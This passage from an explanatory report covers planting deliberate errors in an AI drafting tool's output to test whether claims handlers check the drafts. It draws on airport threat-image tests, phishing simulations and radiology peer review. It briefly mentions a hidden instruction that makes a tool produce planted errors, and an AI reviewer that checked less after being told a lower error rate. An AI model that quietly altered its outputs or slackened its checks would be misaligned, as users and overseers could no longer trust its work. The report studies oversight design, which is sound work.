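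Under-reliance is also common without any tests. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the United States Military Academy at West Point with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct algorithmic advice about 45% of the time. Rejecting correct advice was more common than following wrong advice. An office therefore needs to measure its false-alarm rate before it plants the first error. Without that baseline, it cannot assume that the false alarms it finds after a year of testing came from the tests.

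### When checking is worth the time

Even a handler who never rejects a correct draft can waste time confirming that drafts are correct. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a simple model of how much checking is worthwhile. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

1 − e^(−*V*/*k*)

where *k* is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If *k* is 5 minutes, a handler has a 63% chance of finding the error in 5 minutes and an 86% chance in 10. Repairing an error takes *R* minutes, and missing it costs *c* minutes of someone's time later, so each error she finds saves *c* − *R*.

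The first minute of checking is the most productive, because her chance of finding an error falls the longer she looks. If a share *q* of drafts is wrong, that minute saves roughly *q*(*c* − *R*)/*k* minutes of later work, so checking is worthwhile only if *q* is above *k*/(*c* − *R*). With *k* = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600, this threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%.

A handler should not check drafts when the error rate is below the threshold. Above it, the best checking time is *k* times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the error rate to the threshold, which is about 4 minutes per draft if 2% are wrong and 12 minutes if 10% are wrong.

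If the tool is wrong once in 500 drafts and these cost estimates are right, a handler who approves every draft unread is doing what is best for the organisation, but she will fail every test. A low hit rate on the tests is therefore evidence of complacency only if the work needed more checking than the handler gave it.

The exact number of minutes depends on the assumption that finding an error becomes steadily less likely in this particular way. The more general conclusion that people should check a tool less when they believe it is more reliable holds without that assumption. The model also leaves out false alarms, so it underestimates the harm from excessive suspicion.

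Lijo tested the model in only one experiment, which used an AI reviewer and no people. The reviewer checked short financial briefs of nine figures each, and 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When its instructions gave the correct error rate, the reviewer caught every wrong figure. When the instructions gave a rate of 3%, it made about seven fewer checks per brief and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of the briefs. People may respond quite differently to a stated error rate.

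Suppose a tool gets 0.2% of drafts wrong, and the other figures are the same as before. At that rate, checking isn't worthwhile. The organisation then plants errors in 1% of drafts, and a worker who misses one faces a penalty equivalent to losing 600 minutes, perhaps compulsory training and a lost bonus. She cares as much about real errors as the organisation does, and a planted error that she catches needs no repair.

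If she could catch every error, she would save an average of 7.18 minutes per draft. Real errors account for 1.18 of those minutes (0.2% of 590) and planted errors for the other 6 (1% of 600). Her best checking time is now about 1.8 minutes per draft (5 × ln(7.18/5)). In that time she finds about 30% of errors, which saves the organisation about 0.36 minutes of harm per draft (30% of the 1.18 minutes from real errors).

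The checking therefore takes five times as much time as it saves. At 40 drafts a day, she would spend 72 minutes checking to prevent 14 minutes of harm, and would still miss 70% of the planted errors.

The result depends on how often the organisation plants errors and how heavily it penalises people for missing them. Suppose the claims office has the same costs and penalties, but the tool is wrong in 0.5% of drafts and the office plants errors in another 0.25%. A handler could save at most 4.45 minutes per draft by checking, which is less than *k*, so she would have no reason to check. Tests at that rate would waste little time, but in this model they would not prevent any errors.

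### Why some extra checking may still be justified

The illustration assumes that the organisation knows the tool is wrong only 0.2% of the time, but organisations rarely know this. If the true rate were 5% and the worker believed it was 0.2%, planted errors would lead her to spend the same 1.8 minutes per draft, but the extra checking would prevent almost 9 minutes of harm. It breaks even when the true rate is about 1%.

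Measuring the true error rate takes a lot of work. Lijo calculates that an organisation would need 352 audited drafts without an error to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.85%. Even a tool with a true rate of 0.2% has only about an even chance of producing 352 error-free drafts. If the auditors find one error, they need about 560 drafts in total. The rate can also change when a supplier updates the tool or customers start to make different claims, and old audits are then weak evidence of the new rate.

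Auditing may still take less time than needless checking. If each audit takes half an hour, 352 audits take 176 hours. Twelve workers like the one in the illustration would together waste nearly 12 hours a day on needless checks, so if the audits allowed the office to stop those checks, it would recover the time spent on auditing in about three weeks.

Rare errors can also have serious consequences. If a missed error took 10,000 minutes to deal with instead of 600, perhaps because it led to a lawsuit, the threshold would fall to 0.05%. A tool that was wrong only once in 500 drafts would then justify about seven minutes of checking per draft. Averaging the time lost across all errors can hide such cases, so an insurance office might reasonably check every large payment and very few small ones.

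Overestimating the reliability of an error-prone tool wastes more time than underestimating it. In Lijo's model, when a tool is wrong more than 8.5% of the time, staff who believe it is ten times more reliable than it is lose 33.5 minutes per task, while those who believe it is ten times less reliable lose only 7. This favours caution with a poor tool or one that nobody has audited. When a tool's error rate is well below 8.5%, trusting it too much wastes no time, because nobody should be checking it anyway.

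### How to limit the cost

The coordinator can test for excessive suspicion directly. Peh and colleagues recommend including true but surprising statements alongside the planted errors, and scoring people both on catching errors and on leaving correct content alone. In the claims office, the coordinator could use another stolen bicycle worth £2,300 that the customer had listed separately. The £1,500 limit would not apply, so a draft that paid £2,050 would be correct. A handler who remembered the earlier test might cut the payment to £1,250 and underpay the customer by £800, so the coordinator needs to put a hold on this claim too.

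She should not count every question as a false alarm. Peh and colleagues count stopping or cancelling something that breaks no written rule as a false alarm, but they consider it right to raise the matter with the person whose decision it is. A handler who asks a colleague about the bicycle has spent two minutes and done no harm. If the office marked the handler down for that, she might stop asking about drafts that were wrong.

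The way the office records an objection also affects the result. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, showed experts a mixture of correct AI ratings and planted errors. In comparisons of a planted error with a correct rating, the experts agreed less with the planted error 77% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Yet they revised their own ratings in 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% of cases without one. An office that recorded only whether handlers changed a draft could wrongly conclude that they hardly noticed the errors. It could instead ask them to rate how doubtful each draft in a small sample seems.

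Staff should also know the tool's real error rate, separately from the planted one. The coordinator might write, "The tool got about one draft in 200 wrong last quarter, and we planted errors in about one in 400." Knowing this could make handlers less alert, since people miss more errors when they expect few, but if they have been checking far too much, the office wants them to check less. Separate rates for different kinds of claim would be more useful. If the tool is wrong in 3% of claims with a limit on single items and 0.1% of the rest, staff need to check only the claims with a limit. The figures have to be current, because a reassuring rate from before the last update could do more damage than no figure.

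Penalties should also be proportionate. In the illustration, a worker who didn't care about real errors would have the right incentive to check if the penalty for missing a planted error were about 118 minutes, because 1% of 118 equals the 1.18 minutes per draft that the organisation expects to lose from real errors. A penalty of 600 minutes would make her behave as if the tool were much less reliable than it is. The right penalty rises with the tool's true error rate, so an organisation that doesn't know this rate cannot set the penalty precisely, but it can avoid punishing a single miss severely.

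The coordinator can use the debrief to correct both kinds of mistake. She could tell the handler that the tool is usually right, and also show her by going through the planted error the handler missed and then a few correct drafts the handler changed. Handlers seldom hear about an unnecessary correction unless a customer complains, and customers who received too much are unlikely to complain.

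## How people adapt to the tests instead of the work

So far, the coordinator at the claims office has used test results mainly to start conversations. Suppose her manager links the results to pay. A handler can raise her hit rate by checking drafts more thoroughly, but that takes time every day. It may be easier to learn what planted errors look like, ask colleagues which ones are in use, or query every claim for a bicycle. Her score would go up, but she might catch no more of the tool's own mistakes than before.

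Nobody appears to have published observations of staff who check AI output adapting to the tests instead of the work. The closest evidence comes from airports, where threat image projection (TIP) has been in everyday use for more than 20 years and the scores sometimes have consequences.

### Penalties and prizes at an Italian airport

*Airport security contradictions* (Bassetti, 2017) describes 13 months of fieldwork at an Italian airport where a private company employed more than 100 security guards. Bassetti watched the guards work, filmed about 35 hours of X-ray screening and interviewed 24 of them.

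Guards had 15 seconds to react to a projected threat by pressing a button. If they pressed it when no threat had been projected, they saw a yellow message saying so.

In autumn 2013, the firm responsible for the X-ray equipment replaced the library of 6,000 pictures, as it did every six months. The old pictures had mostly shown weapons and bomb parts, but many of the new ones showed nail files, large bottles of liquid, and even small bottles that passengers were allowed to carry. At the same time, the security company independently began to penalise guards who detected less than 80% of projected images in a month. These guards had to work extra hours unpaid or lost some of their wages, while the three guards with the best scores got a €50 fuel voucher.

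Ordinary luggage is full of small bottles, so guards could no longer spot a test by looking for something dangerous. Many began to press the button for nearly everything except trays with shoes or a laptop. This helped them avoid the penalties, but each press stopped the belt, so the queues grew.

The yellow messages had no negative consequences for the guards. Colleagues and managers used to see frequent yellow messages as a sign of inexperience, but they came to accept them. When one guard told a middle manager that he pressed for all liquids, the manager said he was quite right.

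The guards did not think of this as cheating. One explained that if you are wondering whether a packet of sweets is a test, "then you forget the knife". Pressing for everything let them stop wondering. Bassetti accepts that, given the new pictures, this protected their attention to some extent. She did not measure how many real weapons the guards missed, so the effect on security is unknown, but the hit rate had become a much poorer measure of skill.

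After the guards complained to the labour inspectorate, the company replaced the penalties with a letter and two hours of extra training. The guards kept pressing. Their scores still mattered for a test they had to pass every three years, and the library still contained the bottles. The pictures and the penalties changed at about the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Bassetti argues that guards reacted so strongly because of the combination of the two.

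### Recognising a test without recognising a threat

Guards also learned to recognise particular test images. Bassetti watched one guard correctly identify a test image that looked like three balls. A colleague remembered it because he had once missed it. Neither of them knew what it showed, though the guard guessed three bombs. She would probably pass the same test again, but she might not recognise the same object from another angle.

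Guards showed new test images to whoever was nearby. If they spotted one on a neighbour's monitor, they could tip her off, and the monthly ranking and vouchers did not stop this. Some of this help is valuable, because guards rarely see real weapons and passengers are safer if two people look at the screen. But when a guard responds to a tip, the software credits her with an image her neighbour spotted.

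Some guards noticed that the edges of a projected object were slightly brighter than the rest of the picture, or that the object did not belong in the bag, such as a lipstick in a man's briefcase. To find out how common such clues are, Riz à Porta and colleagues first interviewed nine screeners. Five said TIP sometimes put a threat in an impossible position, such as seeming to pass through the heel of a shoe or floating at an angle above a flat laptop. Four said some images showed things no terrorist would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse.

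The researchers then asked 51 other screeners to rate 600 TIP images from 14 X-ray machines at the airport where they worked. Half of the images came from winter and half from summer, because passengers pack differently in the two seasons. At least 12 screeners rated each image on seven-point scales, and the researchers counted a fault when the average rating rounded to five or more. They found that 24% of images had a badly positioned threat, 26% showed an implausible scenario, and 34% had at least one of these faults. The faults were much more common when the threat lay among loose items in a tray (65%) than when it was in a bag (8%).

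The 34% figure probably overstates what screeners notice at work. The raters had just spent an hour being introduced to the faults, and they had no passengers waiting for bags. When asked only whether an image looked artificial in general, they said yes for 14% of the images.

The faults also seem to have had little effect on scores. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports a simulated screening task in which 83 other screeners looked for threats in the same images. The miss rate was about 6.5 percentage points lower for threats that lay at an odd angle, but only about one image in six had this fault. Without it, the airport's overall miss rate would have been an estimated 12.8% instead of 11.7%. Threats that seemed to pass through other objects were no easier to find, perhaps because screeners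 have to spot a threat before they can see that its position is impossible.

Simple bags made a much bigger difference. Excluding images of uncluttered luggage lowered the hit rate by about ten points. These estimates come from a statistical model, and nobody has corrected the faulty images and tested them again. Still, they suggest that test designers should focus more on keeping planted errors out of easy places than on making them look perfectly natural.

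### What may happen with AI output

Similar habits could develop among people who check AI output, but for now these are predictions.

Planted errors may share a style. The hidden instruction that Hunter and colleagues demonstrated works on many different problems, but it always specifies a very short explanation. If a tool normally writes three paragraphs, staff may learn to check only the two-sentence answers. They would then catch the planted errors but miss the tool's own mistakes, which would usually be three paragraphs long.

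Clues can also come from outside the text. All nine screeners in the interviews said that no noise or delay gave TIP images away. The claims office would need to make sure that nothing outside the text gave its tests away either, since a handler might notice that somebody had edited a draft at 9.40 that morning or put a hold on the claim.

Handlers could warn each other more easily than airport guards can, because a guard has only a few seconds to tip off the person at the next monitor, while a handler can message the whole team. Giving every handler a different error would make a warning about one bicycle less useful, but someone could still write, "They're testing limits this month."

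Tests may also draw staff's attention to the kinds of error that testers plant, as the planted letters did in the laboratory. The Italian guard described a similar effect in the workplace in the remark about the knife.

Hunter and colleagues expect some people to avoid drills by using AI tools their employer does not monitor. A doctor could paste a patient's message into a chatbot on her own phone and send its reply. The hospital cannot plant an error in that chatbot, so she would never fail a drill, however much she relied on AI. The patient's details would also have left the hospital. Hunter and colleagues suggest explaining in the debrief that such tools may be unreliable or insecure. This explanation may not persuade someone who turned to the chatbot to avoid the drills.

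A handler might also ask an outside chatbot to check the official tool's drafts. This could catch real errors as well as planted ones, so it isn't just a way to game the test. But her score would partly measure the chatbot's performance, and the office would not know it was relying on an outside tool.

### When nobody can tell a test from a real error

In November 2004, three American airports evacuated terminals after false alarms about weapons. SecurityInfoWatch's *Screener Errors Triggered False Alarms, Evacuating Chicago's Midway Airport* (2004) reports that a screener at Midway saw an image of a hand grenade that did not disappear from the screen as a test image would have. The passenger left with the bag before anyone could search it, and officials evacuated about 500 people.

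The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport screening in the United States, first blamed the TIP software. It later found that staff had left saved pictures open when they changed shifts. The grenade at Midway and the guns at the other two airports were real weapons from earlier bags, and managers had kept the pictures for training and tests.

In Atlanta in April 2006, a screener saw what looked like a bomb and pressed the button, but the software failed to tell her it was a test. Staff checked the bags on the belt and found nothing. Officials closed the checkpoints for over two hours, which affected at least 120 flights, and Baseline reports that Delta Air Lines put its losses at $1.3 million. *Security scare disrupts planes* (Associated Press, 2006) reports that officials reopened the checkpoints while still unable to say for certain whether there had been a threat.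 Schneier argued in *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation* (2006) that the screeners had followed their procedures correctly, and that the fault lay in a system that let a glitch in one machine shut down an entire airport.

The opposite mistake, taking a real threat for a test, could be far worse. In TSA's *This Isn't a Threat Image Projection (TIP); Stay Vigilant* (2023), an officer in New Orleans describes seeing a semi-automatic rifle on his screen and assuming it was a test. When he found that it wasn't a test image, he understood that the gun was real and called a supervisor, and police took a loaded gun out of the bag.

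A guard who presses the button for every bottle would see hundreds of yellow messages, nearly all of them about harmless objects. She could plausibly come to treat the message as an all-clear, though this habit has not been observed. The Italian guard who pressed the button for all liquids said he did so before sending the item back for a check, so he at least did not treat the message as an all-clear.

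At the claims office's current rates, a third of the errors that handlers come across are planted. If the coordinator planted errors in 3% of drafts, about 86% would be planted, and a handler who found an error could reasonably assume it was a test. She would correct the payment but might not report the error, and the tool would keep making it. The office should tell handlers that if no message appears within a minute, the error is real and they should report it.

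Planted errors can also distort the office's records. If an auditor counted them as the tool's own, the tool would appear to be wrong in 0.75% of drafts instead of 0.5%, and the office might blame the supplier for errors it had planted itself. Once people know this has happened, they may doubt the genuine entries. A manager could dismiss an embarrassing mistake as a leftover test, and a handler could say the same about a payment she had approved carelessly.

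The coordinator already records each planted error, but a colleague, though not the handlers, must be able to search that list at any time. In Atlanta, nobody could quickly find out whether the picture was a test. The office would have the same problem if the list were on the coordinator's laptop while she was on holiday.

### How to make the tests harder to game

Regularly replacing test items makes memorising them less useful. The Italian case shows that somebody also has to check the replacements, because the trouble began with a new library that the security company had not chosen. The claims office could keep a few old errors alongside the new ones. If handlers caught 95% of the old kinds and 60% of equally difficult new ones, they would have learned to spot the kinds of error used in the tests rather than errors in general.

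Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend projecting more threats into bags and fewer onto loose items, where they tend to look unrealistic. The researchers would still keep some on loose items, since screeners might otherwise stop looking there. For the same reason, the office should plant errors in short, simple claims as well as long, complicated ones.

Test items copied from the tool's past errors have the right style and don't depend on anyone's idea of what a mistake looks like. However, the office has only the errors that somebody noticed, and a handler may remember the original claim. The test images that led to the evacuation of three airports in 2004 were also copies of real finds, so a realistic test item needs a reliable label that staff on duty can check.

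Covert tests avoid some of these clues, because the object in the bag is real. The claims office could have someone submit an invented claim of a kind the tool often gets wrong, so any error would be the tool's own. But such tests take more work, and the tool might get the claim right. People also adapt to covert tests. TSA's *Covert Testing* explains that when officers begin to discover the testers' methods consistently, the testers start again with harder ones.

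Low stakes give people less reason to game a test. Since the Italian guards kept pressing after the penalties ended, it is probably better to keep the stakes low from the start than to reduce them later. But even two hours of training or a letter is a consequence, and if a poor result has none, some handlers may stop caring about the test. The manager could respond mainly to the team's results, for example by adding a second check for the kinds of error that most people miss.

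The most direct safeguard is to compare test scores with real errors that come to light later. Scores can rise because people have grown familiar with the test items, as may have happened at the European airport with four years of TIP results. Suppose the claims office's hit rate rises from 81% to 95%. If handlers' hit rate on the tool's real errors has risen by the same amount, the number they miss should fall from about 109 a year to 29. If the office eventually discovers a third of the missed errors, the number it discovers should fall from about 36 to 10. If it still finds 36, the handlers have probably got better at spotting test items but not real errors.

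This comparison takes about a year and works only if the tool's error rate and the office's efforts to find mistakes stay much the same. A supplier's update could halve the number of real errors even if handlers checked no better than before. The comparison also leaves out errors that nobody discovers, so the office should have someone independently recheck a random sample of approved claims.

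## Morale, deception and fairness to staff

The claims handlers may have good reasons to dislike the tests. The coordinator deliberately puts a false figure in a tool their employer told them to use and records whether they notice. At the Italian airport that Bassetti studied, a change to the tests had unplanned effects that could strengthen workers' resistance.

### Deceiving people at work

Volkamer, Sasse and Boehm, in *Analysing Simulated Phishing Campaigns for Staff*, describe a phishing test as an attack by an organisation on its own employees, who are busy trying to meet its targets. They expect this to damage trust in management, and also trust between colleagues, because nobody can be sure whether an odd message comes from a criminal, the security team or a colleague. Some people resent the deception so much that they click on every link in protest.

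A planted error is arguably a worse deception than a fake phishing email. The email usually imitates someone the employee has no particular reason to trust. But the claims tool belongs to the office, which has told handlers that the tool's drafts are usually right and expects them to work at a speed that depends on the tool. A handler could reasonably say that her employer owes her the most accurate draft it has.

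The office can better answer a staff member who objects to the test if it has told her that the coordinator plants errors, and why. She is then misled about one draft, but not about how her employer treats her. The test also requires nothing beyond her job, which is to check every draft for real mistakes, and claimants lose money when nobody does. Neither argument defends an office that keeps the whole programme secret.

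Even an announced programme can use a cruel test. On 14 December 2020 GoDaddy, an American company that sells web addresses, sent staff a test email that promised a $650 holiday bonus and asked for their details. In the email, the company thanked staff for a record year and said it was sorry that they could not hold their annual party. Roughly 500 people failed the test, according to The Copper Courier, an Arizona news site. GoDaddy apologised and said, in a statement carried by NDTV, that the test mimicked real attacks but that the company needed to "be more sensitive to our employees".

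On Sunday 18 August 2024, the IT department of the University of California, Santa Cruz, sent a phishing test that falsely reported an Ebola case on campus. The health centre had to issue a correction the same day, *Phishing email with misleading health information*. Hughey (2024), a vice provost, told his staff in *Update on phishing scams and cybersecurity* that the test copied a real incident but that its topic "caused unnecessary concern". The university apologised, according to Lookout Santa Cruz, and the IT department began reviewing how it prepared such tests.

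Both organisations could defend their emails as realistic, but a test isn't acceptable just because realism makes it more accurate. The Ebola message could frighten even people who read it without clicking on anything. News outlets report the tests that go badly wrong, so these two cases are poor evidence of how often tests upset staff.

Most planted errors in AI output, such as a wrong insurance limit for a stolen bicycle, are unlikely to upset staff. But an AI tool that drafts letters for a personnel department could show a clerk a false redundancy notice for a friend. Before using an error, the coordinator should consider how someone would feel after believing it for an hour, and should leave out anything about the staff's own pay, jobs, health or families.

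### The strain of checking and being checked

Looking for rare mistakes is tiring even without tests. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, a review of research on sustained attention, reports that staying vigilant in stressful conditions takes hard mental work. It cites a study in which detection of targets fell by 15% during 30 minutes of a monotonous task. *When AI works, employees worry* describes a related strain among people who delegate work to AI. They remain responsible for the result, so they keep wondering whether the work is going well and whether hidden errors will surface later. If a handler must also watch for tricks, her employer has chosen to give her another worry.

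*Simulated Stress* (Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2024) measured how people felt immediately after a phishing test. A manufacturing company with over 16,000 employees sent everyone a fake phishing email without warning. Employees who clicked on the link or reported the email were invited to complete a questionnaire, and 408 did. On a scale from 1 to 10, those who had clicked rated their stress at 5.4 on average, compared with 3.4 for those who had reported the email. Those who had clicked were also less confident that they could recognise phishing (3.6 out of 5, against 4.1).

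The clickers' score was almost the same as the 5.5 they gave for an average working day, so these figures do not establish that failing a test is stressful. The people who reported the email were well below their usual 4.8. When asked to compare their stress with the moment before they clicked or reported, clickers said they felt slightly worse and reporters slightly better, each by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Success may therefore have calmed people about as much as failure upset them. Stressed people may also have been more likely to click. Only about 5% of those invited responded, and they may not be typical.

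A high approval rate can also hide a bad reaction. Of the clickers who commented on the campaign, 82% considered it effective, but one person who had clicked wrote of feeling "worthless within the company" and needing to calm down before becoming ill. A manager who saw only the approval figure would not know that anyone needed help, so the coordinator has good reason to talk to handlers herself.

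People may mind tests less when they are routine. Lain and colleagues interviewed 25 employees during their phishing experiment at a Swiss company that had run such tests for years. Many of the 25 had fallen for more than one fake email. Most were positive about the tests, and one was glad to have made the mistake in a test and "not somewhere else". But the interviewees were volunteers, and people who hated the tests may not have come forward.

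Tests can also tell people that they are doing well. Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that threat image projection (TIP) gives airport screeners regular feedback, which research on other jobs links to motivation. Feedback plausibly motivates screeners too, but direct evidence from airports is lacking. Baeriswyl, Krause and Schwaninger noted in *Emotional Exhaustion and Job Satisfaction in Airport Security Officers* (2016) that research on airport security had yet to focus on either subject.

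At the claims office's hit rate of 81%, about four in five messages would be congratulations. The office should send these as reliably as it sends messages about misses.

### Who is to blame for a miss

A handler may miss an error because her employer has made it very hard to catch. Volkamer and colleagues mention a British bank whose campaign told staff to take five minutes before acting on a message. Someone who gets 100 emails a day would need more than eight hours to do this. One of the Swiss employees described the effect of too many emails: "You just click: Next, next, next". Similarly, a handler with 40 claims in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. If her manager raised the target to 60, she would have eight minutes for each, and the extra errors she missed would be recorded under her name rather than the manager's.

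Testers also influence how many people fail. A researcher at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in ITPro's *Businesses are too often 'seduced' by the attractive lure of phishing tests*, warned that an organisation can get "any result you want" by changing the emails. Chance also affects the results. Hofer and Schwaninger found that even seven months of TIP results for cabin baggage were too unreliable to judge individual screeners.

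In *Phishing attacks*, its guidance for employers, the NCSC advises against punishing staff who click on phishing emails. It argues that nobody can spot them all, so punishing staff for clicking on one that their own employer sent "starts to resemble entrapment". Threats also do not reduce the workload that can lead staff to click. The NCSC tells organisations to consult their personnel department before they run any phishing test.

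Still, never holding anyone responsible for a miss would be unfair to claimants and to colleagues who check properly. If a handler knows the policy, has plenty of time and approves most of her drafts within three seconds, her misses are largely her own fault. But a missed error does not by itself show that a handler works this way. Before blaming her, the coordinator should find out how much work she had that day and whether others missed the same error. If nine of the 12 handlers missed it, the cause is probably the tool, the training or the target.

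Blame also makes people hide their errors. The NCSC warns that employees who fear for their jobs will not report mistakes. A handler who realises that she approved a wrong payment may be the only person who knows. If admitting it would damage her record, the office may never get the money back or learn that the tool made the error. Volkamer and colleagues add that someone who falls for a real attack may take it for a test and assume that the security team already knows.

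Testers may even discourage staff from helping one another. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* describes how researchers split staff into 30 groups, partly so that colleagues would be less likely to warn one another about the fake emails. Many of the people Schöps and colleagues interviewed thought nobody should discuss a campaign while it was running. In a real attack, however, a company wants its staff to warn one another. The claims office should therefore let handlers warn each other about any error they find, even if this spoils some of its tests.

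A more open approach may encourage reporting. *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company* (2023) describes a small firm that presented the results of its first phishing test at monthly staff meetings and answered questions. Staff then reported more phishing emails. When the firm sent a second fake email to 83 people, 19 told the support team. The study concludes that this openness disproved the concerns of Volkamer and colleagues. That goes too far, because people can report emails to a manager they distrust, and a small firm can explain itself in person more easily than a large one.

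### What to do with the results

CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, surveyed people who run security awareness programmes and found that over 90% of their organisations used sanctions. CREST's *Phishing your staff* reports that the sanctions range from retaking an online course to disciplinary action, and that 42% of organisations had issued disciplinary warnings for security breaches.

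CREST also ran an experiment comparing three responses to a failed phishing test: a brief message, a compulsory course taken on the spot, and a loss of performance pay. All three made people less likely to fall for phishing. But the course and the loss of pay also made people more anxious, added to their mental workload and seemed less fair, and the course interfered with their main task. The brief message had none of these drawbacks. Participants in an experiment have much less to lose than employees, so real penalties could have worse effects.

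This supports the claims office's practice of sending a message and then having a private conversation. The manager can use the team's results to decide whether to change the tool or the targets, without knowing who missed what. But with only 12 handlers, removing names may not be enough, because anyone who knows the rota could work out who missed an error in a jewellery claim last Thursday. The manager should therefore see quarterly totals for each kind of error rather than a list of misses.

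Retraining makes sense if the conversation shows that a handler did not know the policy. It should take place in working hours, with a lower target that day, or she will see it as a punishment. It won't help someone who knew the limit but had 15 claims waiting.

Taking duties away from someone is much more serious, but an employer cannot always rule it out. If a hospital learned that a doctor regularly approved dangerous prescriptions drafted by an AI tool, it would have to protect her patients, so it should not promise staff that test results will never have consequences. It could promise that missing planted errors will never be enough on its own to lead to discipline, and that it will restrict someone's work only after a longer separate test, a review of their real cases and a chance for them to explain. The restriction can be narrow. For example, an insurance office might ask a colleague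 to countersign a handler's payments above £5,000 until the handler passes another test.

### How radiologists moved away from scores

American radiologists have tried both scoring each other's mistakes and learning from them without scores. In 2002 the American College of Radiology introduced RADPEER, a system in which a radiologist reviews a colleague's earlier report and gives any error a numerical score. A department can then calculate each radiologist's error rate.

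According to *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach*, scoring of this kind led radiologists to under-report errors. The radiologists did not find it valuable, and it very rarely identified a poor performer. The ACR Bulletin's *Bringing Peer Learning to Accreditation* reports that nearly 20 years of scored review had not shown a meaningful impact. One likely reason for the under-reporting is that a bad score may harm a colleague's career, and that colleague may score the reviewer next.

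Many departments have switched to peer learning, in which radiologists discuss instructive cases instead of grading them. *Peer Learning and Operationalizing During COVID-19 Pandemic and Beyond* describes how one abdominal imaging department does this. Radiologists must submit some cases and volunteer others. At a monthly meeting, a committee of colleagues reviews the cases that could be instructive. The department calls its approach a "just culture", meant to educate people and hold them accountable without punishing them.

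Departments that switched to peer learning saw more reports of errors, and their radiologists considered it less punitive and more useful than the old system. Neither result shows that the radiologists made fewer errors. Peer learning also cannot be used to calculate a hit rate, because a case reaches the committee only if somebody has noticed it.

Individual doctors are still assessed. ACR's *Peer Learning FAQs* explains that the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, requires performance measures for each doctor about every nine months, though these need not be error scores. The college has also announced that RADPEER QI, which combines scored review with peer learning, will replace its current scoring system.

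The claims office can both measure the team's hit rate and hold meetings like the radiologists'. A lenient radiologist can keep a colleague's error out of the record, but whoever plants an error in a claim will know if the handler missed it. Once a month, the coordinator could show everyone two planted errors and two real ones, without names, and ask what made them hard to spot. Someone might mention that the policy takes a minute to load, which the office would not learn from a score. The manager must keep these comments out of appraisals, or people will stop making them.

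### Consent, notice and records

It is more realistic for the office to tell everyone the rules in advance and negotiate them with a union or works council (a body that employees elect to represent them) than to ask each handler for consent. An employee cannot easily say no to her manager, and if some did refuse, the results would cover only the people who felt comfortable with the tests.

In some countries the law requires consultation. Volkamer and colleagues explain that most phishing campaigns measure people's performance at work, and so fall under employment and data protection law. In Germany, an employer must consult the works council before covertly assessing staff. Data protection rules, particularly in Europe, may prevent the employer from identifying individuals. Planted errors measure performance even more directly, so similar rules probably apply to them.

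The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation generally requires employers to tell people what personal data they collect and why, to collect no more than they need, and to delete it when they no longer need it. An employer that wants to monitor named people secretly therefore needs an unusually good justification, and wanting more realistic test results is unlikely to be enough. The details vary by country, and an employer should get legal advice before planting any errors.

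The claims office might tell its handlers: "From March, we will plant an error in about one draft in 400. You will get a message each time. Your manager will see only the team's totals, and no single result will count against you." The office can keep the dates secret without making any of this untrue. Hiding the whole programme would gain very little, because the first message would reveal it.

The office also has to decide how long to keep named results. If it deletes them after three months, it will never have more than six or seven for anyone, which is too few to judge a person by, so it would be keeping sensitive records for almost no benefit. It could keep them for a year or more, but for most offices it is probably better to remove the names soon after the debrief. If there is a serious concern about one handler, the office can resolve it sooner with a separate test that contains many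 errors.

Running these tests properly takes time. *To Do This Properly, You Need More Resources* (Brunken, Buckmann and colleagues, 2023) disputes the common belief that phishing tests are quick and cheap. Volkamer and colleagues have seen several organisations abandon or cut back their tests because the IT helpdesk could not cope with the questions.

An organisation could also avoid deception altogether. Lain and colleagues suggest sending emails labelled as tests and having people practise reporting them. They compare these to fire drills, which began as surprises and became scheduled exercises. The claims office could label a draft "This one contains an error" and ask the handler to find it. She would get practice and a reminder without being tricked. But she would not have to decide for herself whether to check the draft, so the office would not find out whether she checks unlabelled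 drafts.

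## Who runs the tests, and what regulators require

The coordinator at the claims office works for the manager whose team she tests, and she has lunch with the handlers. If the manager's bonus depended on the hit rate, she and the manager would both prefer a high one, and she could raise it without cheating by choosing easier errors in a busy month.

The best evidence on how much it matters who runs the tests comes from American airports. Local managers, headquarters staff, contractors and independent auditors have all run covert tests there with guns or fake bombs.

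### When airports test themselves

In the 2010s, staff at each airport ran most of the covert tests for TSA. In 2015 the agency hired a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that screeners did worse when the contractor ran the tests. TSA officials concluded that the local results had probably overstated how well screeners did.

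Officials at seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted said local testers had trouble finding people the screeners wouldn't recognize to play the passengers. Some airports used new recruits, the National Guard or FBI staff. Zenko writes in *How Not to Red Team* that screeners may also spot government employees by how they look or behave in the queue. A tester who feels loyal to the screeners may help them without meaning to.

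TSA then set up a headquarters team to run the same tests as the local teams. In a later report, also called *Aviation Security* (2019), GAO compared headquarters and local results from more than 15,000 tests. At passenger checkpoints, local teams reported higher detection rates than the headquarters team in all three half-years GAO examined. The size of the gap is secret, but it was larger than TSA's standard allowed. For checked baggage, the results were close enough to meet the standard, perhaps because those screeners do not normally see who brought the bag.

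GAO's staff also watched some tests and learned how screeners might recognise them. At one airport, the official in charge of testing routinely stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, a screener said that colleagues often knew about a test because officials hid every fake threat in the same bag.

TSA responded by judging airport directors, from the 2018 financial year, partly on how closely their local test results matched those of the headquarters team. This gives directors a reason to make local tests realistic, whereas a target for the hit rate would give them a reason to make the tests easy. Directors could also bring the two sets of results closer by warning their staff about the headquarters team, so that team still has to arrive unannounced.

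Outside examiners are sometimes more lenient than an organization's own staff. TSA's annual skills exam for screeners had outside examiners until 2010, when the agency's own staff took over. Pass rates then dipped, which officials attributed to the new examiners being less flexible. An outside examiner may be lenient because it wants the client to renew its contract, or because it cares less about the result.

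### How warnings spread

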